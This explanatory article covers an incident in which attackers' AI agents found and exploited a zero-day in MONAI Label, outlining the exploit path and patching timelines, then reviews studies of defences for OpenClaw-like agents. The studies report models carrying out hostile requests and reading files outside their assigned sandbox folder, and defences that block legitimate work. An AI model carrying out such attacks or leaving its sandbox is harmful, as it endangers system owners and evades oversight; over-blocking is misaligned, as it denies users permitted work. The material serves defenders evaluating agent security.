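In November 2026, Amazon described attackers whose AI agents had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a university's server. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework that runs agents for penetration testing. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", leaving the agents to choose the methods.

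One server ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. The agents mapped the application, found an upload feature, and discovered that a file identifier could point outside the storage folder. They went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

The agents gained root access to the machine in a later session, not within those 11 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). They used the flaw to plant a file that Python runs at startup, then triggered a training feature that started Python.

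Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on a database at one university and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server, both without success. The target they did breach had a simple path traversal flaw and required no login by default. Amazon's account therefore doesn't show that agents can break into any server in minutes.

No patch existed when this attack took place in September, so faster patching wouldn't have prevented it either. MONAI Label's maintainers merged a fix into the source code on 19 October, but as of 21 November they still hadn't released a version that included it. Operators could turn on authentication and restrict network access, both of which would have made the original attack harder.

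The case still affects how long an operator can reasonably wait. Once developers publish a fix, attackers can use the changed code to find the flaw more easily than they could from scratch. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, warned that agents can now exploit a new flaw faster than many security teams can assess an alert (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*).

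An earlier warning came in May. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that a criminal group had planned to use such a flaw on a large scale before Google alerted the affected vendor.

CISA added the MONAI Label flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November and gave US federal agencies until 26 November to deal with it. When a serious flaw in an agent framework becomes public, a reasonable rule is to immediately disable or isolate anything that strangers can reach without a login, and to upgrade the same day. If an attacker needs an existing account or needs a user to open a hostile project, the upgrade might wait a few days as long as a temporary restriction blocks the attack. If the flaw depends on a feature the installation doesn't use, the fix can wait for the next regular upgrade once the operator has checked that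 the feature is off.

### What tests of added defences found

Researchers have also tested defences that operators could add to OpenClaw and similar agents. These experiments mostly measure how an agent responds to hostile requests or text. They can help operators choose a model or an approval system, but they don't replace the tests for a missing permission check.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw with six language models on 47 attack scenarios, running each with and without an extra layer that examined tool calls before execution. The layer allowed commands it recognised as safe, checked others for risky patterns and hidden intent, and required a person's approval for anything of medium risk or higher. Each test allowed up to three conversational turns.

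| Model | Blocked without the layer | Additional scenarios blocked | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 4 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 2 | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 8 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 1 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 1 | 19.1% |

Across all six models, the extra layer blocked 18 more of the 282 attacks, raising the share blocked from about 45% to 51%. The choice of model made a much larger difference. These are older models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones, but an operator who changes the model should repeat any security tests that depend on the model's refusals.

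Shan and colleagues calculated the combined rate by adding newly blocked scenarios to those already blocked, so it can't fall below the rate without the layer. If a model refused an attack in the first run but carried it out in the second, the attack would still count as blocked. They also left testing with human approvers to future work, so the results don't show how often a tired or hurried person would approve a harmful command.

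The most striking result, an average block rate of 17% for sandbox escapes, comes from three scenarios in which the "sandbox" was a designated folder. In the tests without the added layer, the researchers logged attempts to leave that folder but deliberately didn't block them. The figure therefore shows that models often agree to read files outside their assigned folder, not how well a Docker container prevents escapes.

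Results also vary between related agents. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* tested OpenClaw and five related agents in more than 1,200 rounds. Overall attack success ranged from 16.0% for MaxClaw to 54.9% for QClaw, with OpenClaw at 19.4%. A defence that works on one agent therefore needs to be tested again on the others.

Removing features can help more than adding a filter. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) compared OpenClaw with SeClaw, a similar agent with added audit modules. With one GPT-5.1 model, the attack success rate was 67.2% on OpenClaw and 29.6% on SeClaw. But SeClaw can't load plugins bundled with skills, which made all 20 attacks of that type impossible, and its smaller set of gateway settings ruled out six more, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the audit modules. The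 results support switching off features that an installation doesn't need.

Defences also interfere with legitimate work. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), turning on the defences reduced the average share of legitimate tasks completed without unjustified blocking from 93% to 89%. The researchers call this a minor reduction, but an operator of a busy installation would notice about four more failures in every hundred tasks.

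*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger difference in its tests of a system that checks actions at the point of execution. On one benchmark, the system preserved usefulness in 1,778 of 2,000 cases, compared with 74 of 2,000 for Faramesh, a rival system. The researchers supplied the policies for at least one of the systems compared, and a different policy might have changed its result. Still, a system that blocks nearly everything can allow few successful attacks and be of little use.

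In *ClawKeeper* (2026), two people reviewed each of 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, and counted a defence as successful only if it stopped the threat without impairing legitimate functions. A single case therefore changes a category's result by five percentage points. An operator can apply the same standard on a smaller scale by running a set of ordinary tasks alongside the attack tests, before and after adding a defence, and recording both results.
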